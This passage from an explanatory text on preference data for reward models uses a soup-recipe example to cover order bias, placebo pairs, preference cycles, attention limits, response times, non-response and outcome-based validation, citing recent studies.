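Dropping inconsistent people is riskier. In a dataset of harm ratings, doing so reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests, because the less consistent annotators also tended to rate content as less harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves a reward model. The retest also does not detect consistent misunderstandings. A cook who always takes "better" to mean "quicker" will pass every time, so it is worth asking a few people what they thought the question meant.

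### Swapping the order

*AgentLens* (2026), which evaluates coding agents, separates the effect of order from the real difference with simple arithmetic. Let s(A, B) be the lead of the first output when A comes first, and s(B, A) the lead of the first output when B does. Then

difference between outputs = (s(A, B) − s(B, A)) / 2

effect of coming first = (s(A, B) + s(B, A)) / 2.

Suppose 65% of readers choose recipe A when it comes first, and 55% choose recipe B when B comes first. A then wins 65% of the time when shown first and 45% when shown second, which averages to 55% if each order is used equally often. A site that always showed A first would report a win rate of 65%, which is 10 points too high because of the order.

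AI judges need the same check. In *When the Judge Acts* (2026), a Qwen model choosing among images changed its choice on 54% of requests when the order changed. On the other 46%, its advantage over random selection was more than twice as large as on the full set. Keeping only stable choices gives better data, but less of it, and probably mostly from easy cases. Balancing the order keeps all the data but doesn't improve a judge's ability to tell which output is better. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), AI judges picked a score from a list. Varying the order of the list improved their agreement with people in 8 of 12 tests, mainly for the most biased judges.

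With real soup, the developer can also serve the same soup in both bowls. In *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs*, most consumers reported a preference between identical samples. *Paired preference data with a no-preference option*, by Christensen, Ennis and colleagues, reports that a sizable share do so even when they can answer "no preference", and offers statistical tests for comparing real and placebo results. Excluding everyone who reports such a preference often leaves only 20–35% of the sample, but in *Paired Preference Tests with Reversed Hidden Demand Characteristics*, 80–90% remained when tasters got unusual instructions and questions. Many tasters probably assume that anyone who hands them two bowls expects them to prefer one, so changing the question is a better remedy than excluding tasters.

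### Looking for cycles

Suppose 90 different cooks vote on each pairing of three soups.

| Pairing | Votes | Lead on the Bradley–Terry scale |
|---|---|---|
| Cumin against bacon | 60–30 | Cumin by 0.69 |
| Bacon against coconut | 60–30 | Bacon by 0.69 |
| Coconut against cumin | 60–30 | Coconut by 0.69 |

Each lead is ln(60/30), or about 0.69 points. Together, the first two rows put cumin 1.39 points above coconut, but the third puts it 0.69 points below, so no set of scores can reproduce the votes. Every cook could still be consistent, because the votes would come out this way if a third of cooks ranked the soups cumin, bacon, coconut; a third ranked them bacon, coconut, cumin; and a third ranked them coconut, cumin, bacon. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) offers the same explanation for cycles in the choices of AI models.

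Pukdee and colleagues prove exactly when a single score can represent people's choices. Each output must have a positive strength h such that, for every pair people compare,

(A's wins over B) / (B's wins over A) = h(A) / h(B).

The score is the logarithm of h. To fit the table, cumin would have to be twice as strong as bacon, bacon twice as strong as coconut, and coconut twice as strong as cumin, which would make cumin eight times as strong as itself.

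They also show that the condition always holds if the winning and losing outputs for a request come independently from two separate sources. A developer could arrange this by pairing recipes from a good cook with recipes from a bad one. If cumin soups made up 20% of the winners and 10% of the losers, cumin's score would be ln(20/10), or 0.69. But the scores would then reflect the developer's opinion of the cooks, which may not match what diners like.

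When no set of scores can represent the choices, training still finds the best-fitting scores, which depend on how often people compared each pair. If all three pairings are equally common, the soups get equal scores, and the model predicts an even split for each pair, although the votes went two to one. If the first two pairings are ten times as common as the third, the scores become about 1.03 for cumin, 0.52 for bacon and 0 for coconut. The model then predicts that cumin will beat coconut 74% of the time, although it actually wins 33% of the time.

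Small samples can produce cycles by chance, so the developer should add up the leads around the loop and compare the sum with its standard error. Here the sum is 2.08, whereas consistent scores would give 0. The standard error is √(3 × (1/60 + 1/30)), or 0.39, so the cycle is very unlikely to be due to chance. With votes of 6–3 in each row, the standard error would be 1.22, and the same sum would be only weak evidence of a real cycle.

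The usual remedy is to fit separate scores for cooks with different tastes, or for more specific requests. If cycles remain, the developer can use a model that scores pairs instead of single outputs, such as the one in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026), but there may then be no single best soup to train towards. Cycles within one person's answers more likely mean the person is tired or guessing. Random choices without ties would form a cycle in 25% of triples, while the painting experts' choices did so in 0.1% to 4.5%.

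### When an even split hides a difference

Developers usually read a 50–50 split as a sign of equal quality. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, shows that it can also mean people didn't look closely. In Xing's model,

log-odds of choosing A over B = η + β × Δ.

Δ is how much better A would seem to someone who had considered everything relevant, β measures attention, and η is a pull unrelated to Δ, such as a liking for whichever recipe comes first. If η is zero, choices split evenly when the recipes are equally good, but also when β is zero, however much the recipes differ in quality. A 55% win rate means log-odds of 0.2, which could come from a Δ of 0.2 and a β of 1, or from a Δ of 4 and a β of 0.05. The 780 comparisons would establish the win rate but not which pair of values produced it. Xing proves that choices alone can't separate Δ, β and η.

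Uneven attention can reverse a fitted ranking. In one of Xing's examples, the true values are 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. With one choice of numbers, 60% of people choose A over B, 60% choose A over C, and 88% choose B over C. This could happen if recipes B and C shared a layout that made C's missing stock obvious. Each majority chooses the better option, but the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. B scores above A because it beats C by so much. The majorities don't form a cycle, but the problem is still detectable because the log-odds leads around the loop add up to 2 instead of 0.

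The sum can't detect a distortion that is the same everywhere. If readers always give short recipes the same advantage, the scores will fit perfectly but will be too high for short recipes.

Xing tested for cycles in 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena. Removing ties and rarely compared models left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs. The part of the log-odds that no scores could represent was 4.2% of the total, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulated votes that followed the Bradley–Terry formula. Chance would produce such a large share less than 1% of the time. But the misfit amounts to only about 0.001 bits per vote after a rough correction for noise, and the evidence for it weakens when ties count as half a win. Xing also acknowledges that pooling different people and requests could cause the misfit. A single score per model therefore seems good enough for ranking these models, and the votes don't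 prove that people were inattentive.

Response times supply some of the information that choices lack about how much better one option is. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. Each choice carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference, while the response time carried 0.035 bits about the size. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. When people looked at one bar for a second longer than the other, they were also more likely to choose it, by about as much as if it were one full step better in quality. But people may look longer at something because they have already decided to choose it.

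*ResponseRank* (2025) uses response times to train reward models on how strong preferences are. With recipes, differences in reading speed could easily hide an effect of under a second. Using response times simply to flag choices made without reading is more promising, since anyone who chooses between two 300-word recipes in four seconds hasn't read them. Recording times also adds almost no work. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), logging people's behaviour added no time to judgements that took just under a minute, while having them explain their reasoning aloud added about five minutes.

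If a split is suspiciously even, the developer can make the difference between the recipes easier to see, for example by highlighting the cooking times or asking "Will the lentils be soft?", and then show the pair to new readers. If a 50–50 split becomes 80–20, the first group probably missed the difference. If the split stays even, the recipes are more likely to be equally good.

### Comparing formats at equal minutes

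A feedback format that gives more accurate answers per judgement may still be less useful per hour if each judgement takes longer. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had 51 lawyers assess AI-written legal work at three intended levels of quality. The lawyers took a median of 1.92 minutes to compare two versions, and favoured the one intended to be better 66.9% of the time. They took 4.73 minutes to score one version against an expert's rubric, and the scores favoured the intended better version 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. Ranking three versions therefore took about 6 minutes with comparisons and 14 with rubrics.

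Comparisons did better on both measures, but the better versions were usually longer. The researchers reversed which version was longer in 300 pairs, and lawyers judged those pairs again. About 66% of the comparisons' advantage over chance was associated with length. Thoroughness may be part of quality in legal work, but Yang and colleagues acknowledge that comparisons may be fast partly because people rely on shortcuts such as length.

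In the painting study, by contrast, ratings did better than comparisons for the time they took. Rankings from three experts' ratings, which took about 84 minutes, had an average correlation of 0.91 with the ranking from all five experts' ratings. One expert's comparisons took about seven hours, and the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.86 with the one from all five experts' comparisons. The ratings had an advantage because three experts are more than half the panel, but they also took only about a fifth of the time. In *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026), comparisons were 60% faster than ratings, but collecting enough of them to train a comparable model saved only 21% of the time.

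For soup recipes, the developer could pay for ten hours of comparisons and ten hours of ratings, then see which better predicts the outcome reports.

### Finding out who did not answer

Suppose 1,000 people receive a recipe, 50 fill in the feedback form, and 80% of those say they would cook it again. The developer picks 60 of the other 950 at random and pays them to answer the same question. If half of them say they would cook it again, the estimate for everyone is 0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 50%, or 51.5%.

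If a follow-up is impossible, a rough estimate of how often people respond can help. In simulated feedback, *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* used this to estimate the true share of good answers to within 4 to 13 percentage points. That is accurate enough to notice a bad set of recipes but not to choose between two good ones. Treating silence as a complaint is worse. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that satisfied users may not copy an answer, and that people rarely copy anything from open conversation.

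If users who don't give feedback turn out to differ from those who do, the developer can ask at another time or make the form easier to find. Some of the people Frik and colleagues tested assumed that the thumbs buttons only recorded a vote, and didn't expect them to lead to a form.

### Predicting outcome reports

For the final check, the developer sets aside recipe pairs, requests and people that played no part in training. Several households cook and compare both soups in each pair. The developer counts how often the readers, or the reward model trained on their choices, picked the soup that most households preferred. The feedback should do better than a coin flip and better than a simple rule such as "pick the shorter recipe". The majority choices on Planorama would have failed this check.

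The earlier formula requires 47 pairs of recipes to detect 70% accuracy and 194 to detect 60%. If four households each cook both recipes in a pair, that comes to 376 or 1,552 soups. A small test can therefore confirm that feedback predicts well, but it can't distinguish slightly useful feedback from useless feedback. Replacing the cooks with an AI judge is risky, because such judges have overlooked fixes that users had asked for.

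Outcomes can also be misleading. Yang and colleagues note that a strong legal brief may lose because of the facts or the judge. A good recipe may fail because the lentils were old, so several households need to try each pair of recipes.

If the feedback fails the test, the developer can try more experienced cooks or ask about one fault at a time. If it still fails, the developer should use the choices only to learn which recipes people want to try. Each revised design needs a new set of outcome reports. If a useless design has a 5% chance of passing, a developer who tests five useless designs has a 23% chance of seeing at least one pass.
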